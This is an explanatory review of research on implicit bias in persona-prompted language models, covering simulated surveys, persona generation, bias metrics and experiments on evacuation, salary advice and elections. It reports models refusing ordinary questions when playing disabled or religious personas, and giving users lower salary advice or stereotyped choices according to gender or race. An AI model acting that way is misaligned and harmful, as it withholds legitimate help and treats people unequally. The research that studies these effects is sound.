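# Implicit bias in persona-conditioned language models: why demographic labels alone do not explain skewed outputs

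## What a persona prompt contains and how bias can enter it

A persona prompt is text that tells a language model which person to answer as, or which person it is talking to. Researchers and companies use such prompts to get survey answers without surveying anyone. They describe thousands of people, ask a model the same question once for each description, and treat the answers as a sample. The method dates to 2023, when Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3, given short descriptions of people, reproduced attitude patterns from US surveys. It is now used for opinion estimation, market research and pretesting questionnaires, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026). A model that stands in for a person is called a simulated user, and one built from data about a single real person is called a digital twin. The answers are often skewed. In *How well synthetic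 samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

A researcher might tell a model to answer as "a 45-year-old woman from Ohio" and ask whether it would buy an expensive car that is easy on the environment or a cheaper one that is not. The researcher then asks again, adding a paragraph that says the woman runs the front office of a dental practice, sings in her church choir and grows vegetables at weekends. Nothing in the paragraph concerns cars or money, and her age, sex and state are unchanged. If the model's choice changes anyway, those three labels alone cannot explain the change.

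The car question comes from *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which ran a large version of this comparison on six open models released before 2025, including Llama 3.1 70B. The more of a persona a model had written, the more the simulated buyers favoured the expensive green car. The team had no human answers to that question, so they could show that the answers shifted but not which version was more accurate.

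### How a simulated survey is made

A skew can enter at any of four steps. Someone chooses the attributes, a generator model writes the persona from them, a simulator model answers as the persona, and someone adds up the answers. The same model may write the persona and answer as it.

Bias can enter when researchers choose a persona's attributes. Census tables mostly cover one attribute at a time, so a researcher who draws income from one table and insurance from another can create a person who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 people per state from data that show how age, sex, race and state occur in combination. Many studies take less care. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies and found that only 35% discussed how representative their personas were. Gender appeared in 25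 of the studies and disability in five.

The choice of which attribute to mention in the prompt can also change the answers. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had GPT-4o play people deciding whether to leave home ahead of a possible flood. Personas with a stated gender evacuated 73% of the time on average, while personas with a stated political ideology did so 39% of the time. People with a political ideology also have a gender, so the two figures probably can't both be accurate for the same population.

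The generator model then adds details that the attributes do not specify. Li, Chen and colleagues instructed theirs to write a "detailed, diverse, and vivid" persona consistent with every given attribute, which left the person's job, religion and temperament to the model. The resulting narratives often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. A population of contented, sociable people may well answer social questions differently from the real population, even if its ages and races match the census. In the flood study, the generator could influence the outcome more directly, because it was instructed to say how likely the person would be to evacuate and the simulator received the resulting text before making the decision.

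When the simulator answers, its own associations with a word like "conservative" can affect the result, and so can the instructions around the question. The prompt in the car study required a single letter with no explanation and, where several answers fitted, a random choice in proportion to probability. Crainic, Yee and Koh point out in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* that researchers make many such choices without disclosing them, including the framing of the question, the number of worked examples and the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

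Combining the personas' answers can also mislead. With 1,000 personas per state, an unweighted total counts Wyoming as much as California. Averages can look accurate even when the individual answers behind them are wrong. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas, each based on one real respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared the models' answers with that respondent's own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

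### Four kinds of persona

The woman from Ohio could reach the simulator model in any of these forms:

| Kind | What the simulator model reads | Who supplied the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | "You are a 45-year-old woman from Ohio." | Nobody; there is none |
| Table of attributes | Age: 45. Sex: female. State: Ohio. Education: some college. Openness: low. | A survey file or a generator model |
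| Free narrative | A page about the dental practice, the choir and the vegetable plot | A generator model |
| Profile of a real person | Her own answers to a long questionnaire or interview | The woman herself |

Prompts that contain only demographic labels make the cleanest experiment, because little else in them could cause a difference. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that state the attributes as facts and then give the survey question, with no story. However, labels carry little information about individuals. The same paper cites a regression analysis in which persona variables accounted for less than 10% of the variance in most subjective tasks.

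Readers can't tell from a table who filled in its cells, even though a table looks more objective than a story. Li, Chen and colleagues used two versions of persona tables. In one, a model chose attributes such as income and occupation, mostly from the Census Bureau's fixed categories. In the other, it also added politics, personality scores and "defining quirks", many of them as free text.

Free narratives are common because they are easy to generate in bulk. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes one large collection, Nemotron Personas, which combines demographic fields with passages on career goals, skills and hobbies. Wood (2025), in *DeepPersona*, generated much longer personas, with roughly a megabyte of text each, and reported that they narrowed the gap between simulated and real survey answers by 31.7%. This result counts against the view that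 model-written detail always does harm.

Profiles of real people take more work to build. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set built by asking 124 Americans 141 questions each, which took about two hours per person. Such data let a researcher describe the same person in different amounts of detail. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) sets out a full persona, a summary, a demographics-only version and an empty one. A summary written by a model is a hybrid, because the person supplies the facts and the model selects which to stress.

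### Measuring the skew

Explicit bias is a difference between groups that a model states when asked directly. Implicit bias is a systematic difference in a model's choices or performance between personas that the model does not openly state or justify. Li, Shirado and Das measured both in the same situations. To measure explicit bias, they told the model that somebody had evacuated and asked for that person's most likely gender, with "unknown" among the options. To measure implicit bias, they had 100 personas per group decide whether to evacuate. GPT-4o showed significant explicit bias in 1 of 12 cases and significant implicit bias in 11. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark, instead uses "implicit" to describe prompts that signal an identity through characteristics without naming it.

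The usual measure of such gaps is the demographic parity difference, or DPD. Let r(g) be the share of personas in group g that choose a given action. Then

DPD = max r(g) − min r(g),

the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play 20 personas per group in several hundred everyday situations. One of them was whether to complete the census online. Of the very conservative personas 5 out of 20 did so, a rate of 0.25, and of the very liberal personas all 20 did, a rate of 1.00. The DPD is 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75.

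Small samples produce gaps by chance. If two groups of 20 both choose by coin toss, their rates will differ by about 0.13 on average, and among six such groups the highest and lowest rates will be about 0.28 apart. Alexander and colleagues therefore simulated the gaps expected if every group had the same rate, and kept only the scenarios whose gap was rare under that assumption. They also let the model rewrite a scenario up to three times when no gap appeared. Because they selected their 506 cases for showing a gap, the cases can't be used to estimate how common implicit bias is.

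A DPD contains no information about real people, so two more terms are needed. Over-accentuation means showing larger differences between groups than exist among real people. If 55% of real women and 45% of real men support a measure, a simulation that returns 75% and 25% over-accentuates. Within-group uniformity means giving members of a group nearly the same answer although real members differ. If 70% of real women and 70% of real men support the measure, but every simulated person supports it, the DPD is correctly zero, but the simulation omits the 30% of each group who don't support the measure.

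Both faults appear in current models. Among the 124 Americans, demographic similarity explained about 1.5% of the variance in how alike two people's answers were. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that labels-only prompts often more than doubled that share across seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the GPT-5.4 scenarios, all 20 personas in at least one group gave the same answer 48.6% of the time, despite having different backgrounds and personalities. That figure is probably inflated, because a search for large gaps favours scenarios in which some group sits at 0% or 100%. Suchecki and Florès did not select for gaps and still found that the persona influenced answers far too much. Measured against the spread of human answers, it accounted for 0.617 of the variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.468 in GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.192 in the real respondents.

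### Playing a person and serving one

In a simulated survey, the model plays the person. In another common use, the model serves a user it takes to be that person. Studies of one use are often cited as evidence about the other. The prompt's grammar usually distinguishes them. "You are a conservative person" assigns a role, while "I am a woman. I have 2 kids" describes the user; Batzner and colleagues list both among the prompts they reviewed. Even without such a statement, a model can infer a user's identity from cues such as a name, a dialect, a hobby or an earlier conversation.

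In one example from *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B answered yes to a health question when the prompt described no user or stated that the user was non-binary, but no when it stated that the user was a man or a woman.

The two uses need different standards. When a model simulates people, a gap between groups can be correct, because real groups differ on some questions, and only human answers can show how wide it should be. When a model serves people, the right answer is often the same for everyone. Doctors had verified that the correct answers to the medical questions in that benchmark do not depend on who is asking, so a gap there is a fault, and no survey is needed to show it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports substantial differences in performance across 18 user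 identities in every model tested, with gpt-oss the worst.

A personal agent serves its user by guessing what she would choose, and those guesses can rest on stereotypes. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that picks a two-stop flight over a direct one because of an unstated, stereotyped assumption about what the user would pay.

### Two readings of the question

The claim that demographic labels do not explain the skew can mean two things. One is that the labels fail to predict it, so an analyst who knows only that a persona is a 45-year-old woman from Ohio cannot forecast which way her answers will lean. The other is that the labels predict the skew quite well but affect the answers only through the details the generator adds in response to them. For example, the word "Ohio" might lead the generator to write a church into the story, and the simulator might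 then respond to the church. If so, a persona from New York with the same church and choir should give the same answers.

Much of the evidence does not separate these readings. Alexander and colleagues repeated 306 of their scenarios on two other models, and the ordering of the groups reappeared in 92.8% of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.1% on Qwen3.8-Max. But both models received the same personas as GPT-5.4, so the labels, the stories or both may have produced the ordering. Separating their effects requires an experiment that varies label and story independently.

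There are five possible explanations for the skew, and several could be true at once. The simplest is that the labels themselves cause it, because the simulator model learned in training to associate the names of groups with certain choices. The skew may instead come from the background stories, if the generator model's own associations with the group shape what it writes. Some of it may come from what the prompt leaves out, since a model given only "woman, 45, Ohio" may fill in an income, a religion and a party. Results may also depend on whether the prompt conveys an identity through a name, a dialect or a direct statement. Finally, personas may contain too little about any actual person, in which case adding details from real people should reduce the skew.

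## The view that demographic labels cause the skew

If labels cause the skew, a phrase such as "a very conservative person" is enough to change a model's answers. Language models learn from text in which the names of groups appear beside particular jobs, tastes, beliefs and failings. When a prompt contains one of those names, the model gives more weight to whatever appeared with it in training. Later training teaches the model to reject stereotypes when asked about them, but it may leave the associations in place. The experiments on this question change the prompt and not the training data, so they can show that a label has an effect, but its origin in training remains an inference.

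### Labels and exam questions

Exam questions make a good first test because the right answer to a chemistry problem does not depend on who is answering. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 24 sets of questions on subjects from law to programming and told them to answer as one of 19 personas. The models were two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, all long since replaced. Each persona was just a label, such as "a religious person" or "a lifelong Republican", with no name or backstory.

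GPT-3.5 performed as well when prompted to be "a human" as it did with no persona. Compared with that "human" baseline, its accuracy fell by more than 35% when the persona was a physically disabled person or a religious person, but it did not fall significantly when the persona was a man, a woman or a white person. Accuracy differed significantly between the able-bodied and disabled personas on 23 of the 24 sets. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly, it produced an argument that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

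Part of the loss in accuracy came from refusals, in which the model wrote, for example, that as a physically disabled person it could not do the calculation. Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the disabled persona and 49% for the religious one, but under 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics. To exclude refusals, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions the model had attempted as both. On college mathematics, GPT-3.5 was still 39% less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. A reader could detect this bias only by comparing scores, not from a single wrong answer.

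Instructions to avoid stereotypes made little difference. Changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for the history questions did help, so even in 2023 a single added detail could outweigh a label.

The size of these drops depends partly on how the prompts were worded. One prompt told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which comes close to telling it to guess how able the person is. One of the three wordings raised the disabled persona's average drop from 40% to 53%.

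Personas affected scores more than rewording did in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024), which tested seven models with 162 personas and, as a control, 30 wordings of "a helpful assistant". Averaged over three datasets, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 20.77 percentage points apart. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.58 points.

The refusal rates fit poorly with the label view. Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of requests when given the persona of a "black person" and 3.00% when given that of an "african-american person". In the United States the two phrases describe largely the same people, so an association with the group should apply to both. The model seems to have reacted to the words at least as much as to the group they name.

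### A default person

*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) tests what models assume about people in conversation, which exam scores can't show. Five models (GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters) played a character called Blake, who replies to a character called Alex in 100 scenarios about hiring, healthcare, housing and similar matters. The names stayed the same and only the labels changed, so Blake might be an immigrant in one run and native-born in the next.

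To measure the effect, Tan and Lee turned each reply into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If e₁ is the vector for the reply with labels and e₀ the vector for the reply without them, the distance between the two is

C = 1 − (e₁ · e₀) / (|e₁| |e₀|).

C is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows as the replies diverge. They reasoned that if a label barely changes the reply, the model had already assumed that the label applied. They concluded that the models default to a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born white man who is an atheist and a political centrist.

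Some parts of that portrait are better supported than others. For Blake, the character whom the model played, all five models shifted least when he was able-bodied, and four of the five when he was middle-aged, native-born or an atheist. Only three did so when he was white, and only three when he was a centrist. Politics had three options, so if five models picked at random, at least three would agree 63% of the time. The evidence for "man" is weaker still, since two models shifted least for a male Blake and two for a female one. Male was the clear default only for Alex. Tan and Lee also give the number of demographic axes as nine, but their table lists eight.

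Another problem with the reasoning is that a label may leave a reply unchanged either because it matches the model's default or because it carries little information. "Average-looking", another label with a small effect, could easily be one that carries little information.

The experiment is more convincing as evidence that labels change replies at all. When Blake was old and Alex young, Gemma 2 9B had Blake call Alex "honey" and "kid". GPT-4o mini, which judged quality, rated the replies without labels better in the three cases where labels changed the reply most. In all five models, the quality of replies also varied more between identities when Blake had power over Alex, for instance as a supervisor. In GPT-4o mini, the variation grew by 55.5%. Because the names were fixed and there was no story, the labels are the only plausible cause of the difference between a labelled reply and its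 unlabelled counterpart. This makes the experiment a cleaner test than most later ones, although it covers only small models from 2024.

### The atlas of everyday decisions

The broadest evidence on recent models comes from Alexander and colleagues, who looked for group differences in ordinary activities. They began with the American Time Use Survey, a government survey that sorts people's daily activities into 17 categories and 465 specific activities. After dropping 114 that were too vague or unsuitable, they paired 268 of the rest with each of three traits (race, gender identity and political ideology), for a total of 804 pairings.

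For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a short scenario with two reasonable actions. The scenario could not hint at the trait under test. For example, the team ruled out a choice between "exploring international foods" and browsing local products because it might link race with foreignness. GPT-5.4 then wrote 20 personas for each group and chose an action as each persona. If the gap between groups was below 0.12 after about a third of the personas had chosen, the team dropped the scenario. Otherwise, they ran all 20 per group and kept the scenario if the gap was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Two researchers then read the surviving scenarios and tried to guess the trait. The team removed 26 scenarios that gave it away and three that made little sense, which left 506 cases across all 17 categories.

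These six cases give an idea of the range. The last column is the demographic parity difference (DPD).

| Situation | Action counted | Highest group | Lowest group | DPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organising household tasks | Use the building's shared digital reminders | Liberal and very liberal, 20 of 20 | Very conservative, 0 of 20 | 1.00 |
| A spreading rash | Book a clinic slot in an app | Asian, 18 of 20 | Native American and Pacific Islander, 0 of 20 | 0.90 |
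| A stranger tries the front door | Set off the outside siren | Female, 16 of 20 | Male, 3 of 20 | 0.65 |
| Waiting for a job interview | Join the other applicants' conversation | Pacific Islander, 13 of 20 | White and Asian, 0 of 20 | 0.65 |
| Arriving at a class | Make one's own name tag | Non-binary, 20 of 20 | Male, 10 of 20 | 0.50 |
| Reading to a child at bedtime | Read the extra page | Very conservative, 17 of 20 | Liberal, 8 of 20 | 0.45 |

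Some groups made similar choices in unrelated scenarios. Very conservative personas preferred paper to screens for both a census form and a list of chores. Non-binary personas sought privacy. During a volleyball match, all 20 walked to a quieter restroom farther away, compared with 11 of the 20 male personas. At a government office, 18 of the 20 non-binary personas waited for an enclosed window instead of going sooner to an open desk.

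The pattern for race is weaker. In 20 cases that offered a choice between a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas. Their rate was lower in 15 of the 20 cases (p = 0.041). The team examined five kinds of choice, so a p-value this close to the threshold is weak evidence.

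The label view predicts that patterns will recur across scenarios. If the model associates "non-binary" with privacy, the association should appear at a volleyball match as readily as at a government office. The unanimous groups, which appeared in 48.6% of the scenarios, also seem to support the view, because the label was the only thing that all 20 members of such a group certainly shared. Political moderates were unanimous most often, in 34 cases.

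The third piece of support is the agreement between models. Alexander and colleagues repeated 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. In more than 92% of them, the ranking of the groups correlated positively with GPT-5.4's, which random rankings would do about half the time. The typical match was much closer, with a median correlation of about 0.90 for both models. The models agreed less on details, as only about 53% of cases had the same two groups at the extremes, and the gap between groups disappeared in 14 cases on Gemini and 10 on Qwen. The preference for privacy was similar across models. In the 13 relevant cases, non-binary personas took the more private option 71.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 74.2% on Gemini and 76.9% on Qwen.

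### Small effects on tests, larger ones in advice

Other studies have changed a label and found almost no effect. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) repeated the exam experiment on four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with prompts as short as "You are a female." They used 100 questions in each of 18 subjects and compared personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or type of migrant. Only five of the 720 comparisons were significant, when a 5% threshold would allow for up to 36 false positives. Two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

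This result contradicts the 2023 one less than it seems to. The new test left out disabled and religious personas, which had the worst losses in 2023. Sex and race had mostly mild effects then too. The new prompt also asked only for the letter of the right answer and did not tell the model to imitate anyone's abilities, and the models were newer. Any of these changes could account for the smaller effect. With 100 questions per subject, the test could miss a gap of a few points, but it is very unlikely to miss one of 35%.

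The same four models behaved differently when a user asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The researchers changed only the user's description of themselves and repeated each request 30 times. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, where chance would produce about 20. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men, and mostly lower ones to refugees. Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the labels with the highest suggested salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This result should not be taken as typical, because the personas were chosen as extremes.

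The label in the salary test describes the person the model is helping, so the test can't show how the model would answer if it were playing a woman or a refugee. But the test is good evidence that a label alone can change an answer, because the prompt contained no story that could have changed it instead.

Refusals have also changed since 2023. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 15 personas on 16 open models. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time with a persona, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10% of the time. Personas added little to Llama 2 13B's rate, because it refused about 75% of the same kind of request without one. *No for Some, Yes for Others* concludes that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. That may be right for the newest Llama and Qwen models tested, which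 hardly refused at all. But personas accounted for practically all the refusals in two other models. The older Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17.27% of the time with a persona and never without one, and Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18% of the time with a persona and almost never without one.

Labels also have little effect on some simple judgements. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports very high agreement between personas on a commonsense task and on classifying text as positive or negative.

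Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, gave three models a psychological questionnaire about beliefs on gender and sex, collecting 5,750 responses each from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The scores hardly varied with the persona's ethnicity or gender, although white and male personas scored slightly higher on one scale in two of the models. Scores differed much more between models. However, the prompts never stated a group. They gave only a surname typical of one, preceded by "Mr." or "Ms.", and a model that would respond to "a Hispanic woman" may not respond to a surname. Schelb and colleagues also warn that the absence of an effect may not carry over to more detailed personas.

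Apart from the questionnaire, these results are fairly consistent. A label has the least effect when the question has a right answer that the model has learned, and more when the model has to predict what somebody would want or accept. Better models are not necessarily less biased in the second kind of task. In the flood study and its companion scenarios, Li and colleagues found larger gaps between groups in GPT-4o's decisions than in those of earlier models.

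### Whether the label or the story moved the choice

The atlas would be the best evidence for the label view if the simulated people had differed only in their labels, but they also differed in their names, backgrounds and preferences, all written by GPT-5.4. The instructions for writing these details make this confound worse.

GPT-5.4 received a label, such as "very conservative", and was asked to write a persona of two or three sentences, including how the person would approach a question taken from the scenario. For the household tasks, the question was how this person chooses between a shared system and "a self-managed routine", so the persona may well say that the person trusts a paper planner. In a separate step, GPT-5.4 received the name, the description and the scenario, and chose an action. The prompt for this second step had no field for the label, so the model could see it only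 if the description mentioned it.

The descriptions may therefore have settled the choice before the simulated person was asked to make it. This would explain the unanimous groups, because 20 descriptions that all mention a love of paper will produce 20 paper planners. It would also explain much of the agreement between models. Gemini and Qwen received the same descriptions as GPT-5.4, so they could reproduce its ordering just by following the preferences stated in them. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they have the same associations.

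The label still contributes to the skew. Within each scenario, the team varied only the label when GPT-5.4 wrote the personas, so a consistent difference between groups must have started with the label. But the atlas can't show whether a model given only the words "very conservative" would also choose the paper planner. It might not, since answers in the car-buying experiment shifted as a model wrote more of the persona.

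Because the atlas was built by searching for gaps, it can't be used to estimate how common they are, and some of the gaps it reports may be false. GPT-5.4 was instructed to produce scenarios in which its own associations could surface, and after a failed attempt it received the size of the gap and the p-value before trying again. When no real difference exists, three attempts at a 5% threshold have up to a 14% chance of producing a false positive. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 20 to 0, but it might explain some of the smaller ones, such as the bedtime reading case (p ≈ 0.025).

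*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) describes an audit of 120,000 personas written by 12 models. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini were among the most biased, more so than the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Within some model families, a persona's occupation tended to correlate with its sexual orientation.

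## The view that background stories written by the model carry the skew

On the story view, most of the skew comes from the details that a generator model invents to fill out a persona. The generator picks details it associates with the labels, or details it tends to give any persona, and the simulator bases its answers on them. GPT-5.4 may have done this in the atlas of everyday decisions.

Researchers can test this view by having a model write more about the same people without changing their labels. If the view is right, the model's answers should shift in the direction its writing leans.

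### The same people at greater length

In the largest check of this kind, Li, Chen and colleagues had language models describe people they had sampled from census data at three increasing levels of detail.

| Version | What the generator model added | Party or ideology? |
|---|---|---|
| Census labels | Nothing; age, sex, race and state only | No |
| Objective table | Income, education, marital status and similar facts | No |
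| Subjective table | Personality scores, religion, political views | Yes |
| Narrative | A free description | If the model chose to mention it |

The team used the same six open models as for the car question and has published about a million of the resulting personas. It had simulator models vote as these personas in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections and answer 500 opinion questions.

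The simulated vote moved towards the Democrats as the generator wrote more. When it wrote the most, the Democratic candidate won every state, whereas Donald Trump won 31 states in the actual 2024 election.

For the opinion questions, the team used an alignment score, which measures how close two sets of answers are. If P and Q are the shares of people who choose each option in the two sets, then

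A = 1 − W(P, Q).

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose 60% of one group and 90% of another choose the greener of two cars. Thirty per cent of the answers must switch options, so W is 0.3 and the alignment is 0.7. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", moving an answer from end to end adds more to W than moving it one step. The score has no sign, so it shows how far apart two sets of answers are but not which one is further left. It also compares only totals, so it could reach 1 even if the wrong people held each opinion.

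Opinions became more skewed with the longer descriptions, as the votes had, and the language of the personas became more positive.

One of the six models, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead. This exception is compatible with the story view, under which generators with different leanings should produce different drifts. If length alone pushed answers to the left, every generator should have that effect. But Yi-34B may also lean right when it answers, and a test in which the same model writes the personas and plays them can't separate the two influences.

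Li, Chen and colleagues therefore had some models answer as personas that other models had written, and the answers still drifted left. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2026) describes a similar test with a newer simulator. Li and Yao gave GPT-4.1 the personas that Llama 3.1 70B had written for nine states and asked for votes in the 2024 election, which took place after GPT-4.1's training data ended. With census labels alone, GPT-4.1 picked the right winner in eight states. With the objective tables it did so in only five, and the predicted Democratic share was higher in all nine than with the labels alone. Kamala Harris won three of the nine states, and a higher predicted share could hardly have cost her those, so the four errors were almost certainly in states that Trump won.

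GPT-4.1 was the simulator in both runs and had no part in writing these personas, so the details that Llama added must have caused the change. This is the clearest single piece of evidence that model-written background stories carry the skew, although it covers only nine states and one pair of models.

Some of the cheerfulness also carried over into dialogue. When Li and Yao had GPT-4.1 write conversations among three of the personas, it rarely gave them any emotion except optimism, and it made the introverts talk like extroverts. Part of that tone may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than from the personas.

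### Labels that the generator adds

These experiments kept the sampled labels fixed, but the generator added new ones to the personas, including party and ideology in the subjective table. If it writes "Democrat" for most personas, the label view can explain a Democratic landslide, which is part of the drift, as well as the story view can.

Party can't explain the change that Li and Yao found, because the objective table doesn't include it, but education and income might. Americans with degrees vote Democratic more often than those without, so a generator that gives degrees to too many personas would produce too many Democratic votes even if the simulator were perfectly accurate. When Li and Yao gave GPT-4.1 the attributes of real voters and asked which had influenced its predictions most, education and household income ranked highest. However, a model's account of its own reasons is weak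 evidence, and nobody has yet reported which of the added fields changed the votes.

Education is a demographic label even when a model has assigned it. The election results therefore show that model-written content, not just model-written stories, changes answers, since a table with no narrative was enough to change them. The position paper *Synthetic Persona Needs Explicit Grounding and Standardized Reporting* asks researchers to state where each piece of persona information comes from. That record would at least let readers see which labels came from the census and which from the generator.

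The labels-only simulation also had large errors in its vote shares, even though it picked the right winner in eight of nine states. GPT-4.1 gave Harris 98.2% of the vote in California and Trump none, whereas the real figures were 58.7% and 38.5%. All the Black personas voted for Harris, compared with about 83% of real Black voters, and 75% of the Native American personas chose a third party. Li and Yao suggest that too much information in a persona may mislead the simulator, but their own results show that very little information also misleads it.

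The bare labels produced over-accentuation, whereas the added details pushed every state in the same direction. A shift in the average does not by itself widen the gap between Black and white personas or between women and men. A story could even narrow such a gap while making the overall result worse. The election experiments are therefore good evidence that generated details bias a simulation, but weaker evidence about implicit bias between groups.

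### Descriptions written for the decision

Li, Shirado and Das measured gaps between groups directly across the flood warning and three other decisions, and varied the persona to see how it affected them. In the barest condition, the model received a name and a label such as "Female". In another, it also received a general description of the person's background, personality and preferences. In the fullest condition, the original one, the generator also had to cover the decision the persona would face.

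GPT-4o's decisions about the flood did not differ significantly by gender or race when it was given only a name and a label, or when it was given the general description. The gaps appeared only when the description covered evacuation. Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the other two models in this comparison, showed similar trends.

These results support a narrow form of the story view but count against the broad form, in which any model-written biography carries enough stereotype to change a decision. If the broad form were right, the general descriptions should have produced a gap. A modest gap could have gone unnoticed, because with three groups of 100 and evacuation rates near 70%, a difference must reach about 15 percentage points to be significant. But the large gaps appeared only when the generator had, in effect, already answered the question.

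The pattern was less clear for political ideology. A plausible reason is that the label "very conservative" helps predict a person's choices even without a story, while knowing that someone is "female" is little help in predicting whether she will leave home ahead of a flood.

GPT-4o's reasons for its decisions suggest how the descriptions influence them. In one scenario, a person is about to leave for a protest when a "Community Safety Coalition" advises against going. For this scenario, the generator had to describe how far the person puts orders from authority figures above independent judgement. Ninety-nine of the 100 Asian personas stayed at home, while none of the 100 Black or 100 Native American personas did. Eighty Asian personas mentioned safety or respect for authority in their reasons, compared with one Black persona and six Native American ones. Eighty-four Black, 71 Native American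 and 20 Asian personas used phrases about standing up for something or supporting a community. One Asian persona explained its choice by describing itself as "someone who values safety, order, and respects authority".

A reason of that kind may well be quoted from the persona's background story. The generator had to assign each person an attitude to authority, and it apparently did so by race. The simulator could then have the Black personas go to the protest and the Asian ones stay home without adding any stereotype of its own.

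Political ideology had a similar effect on a choice between two careers. Of 200 conservative or very conservative personas, 198 chose to become a plumber, while 124 of the 200 liberal or very liberal ones chose to become an astronaut. Of the conservatives, 199 mentioned family or community, compared with 85 of the liberals.

The paper's appendix lists an instruction to describe what the person shares on social media under the career decision, and lists the instruction about what the person values in a career under a scenario in which someone decides whether to share an article attacking a political opponent. The swap may be only an error in the appendix. If the experiment used the prompts as printed, the career personas contained nothing specific about careers, and the near-unanimous choice of plumbing would be better evidence that the skew comes from the label or a general story than from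 a description written to fit the decision.

Each model in the study also wrote the personas it played. The three conditions show how changing the description affects the outputs, but not whether another model given the same description would have avoided the skew.

### Comparison with real differences

A generator that links women with evacuation may be reproducing a real difference. Li, Shirado and Das searched for studies of how real groups behave in such situations. They began with 131 papers, kept 47 and derived 23 predictions, six of which had direct support from more than one paper. GPT-4o's personas matched all six in direction. For example, women evacuated more often than men, conservatives evacuated less often than liberals, and people at the political extremes shared the hostile article more often than centrists.

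The six-out-of-six result is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the six predictions was that men would choose to be astronauts more often than women, and the only nonsignificant gap among GPT-4o's 12 gender, race and ideology gaps came from that scenario. The comparison also could not detect gaps the model had invented. Studies that find no difference between groups often go unpublished, so a literature search will mostly turn up differences.

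The abstract describes the simulated gaps as "markedly amplified", but the team did not measure amplification. It compared only the direction of the gaps with published studies, because those studies had not put people in the same situations. Amplification is still likely, since it is hard to imagine a real protest at which 99 of 100 Asian Americans obey a warning and all 200 Black and Native American people ignore it.

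### What models write about race

For the story view to hold, the demographic label must affect the story the model writes, and the story must affect the model's answer. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, AAAI-26, 2026) provides evidence for the first effect by comparing model-written personas with people's own accounts of themselves. The researchers asked 126 Americans six open questions, including what an average day was like and which values guided their decisions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as matching personas. Some prompts stated only the person's race, while the fullest also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

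The team identified the words that set each group apart by comparing each word's odds of appearing in that group's texts with its odds in the white group's texts, and keeping the words with a statistically significant difference. They measured how varied each group's texts were by the average distance between the vectors for every pair of texts, which is similar to the measure Tan and Lee applied to replies. The words in the table come from all prompts, while the diversity scores come from the prompts that stated only race.

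| Group | Distinctive words in the model-written texts | Diversity, models | Diversity, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, jazz | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom | 1.101 | 1.905 |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, kimchi | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, roots | 1.190 | 1.974 |
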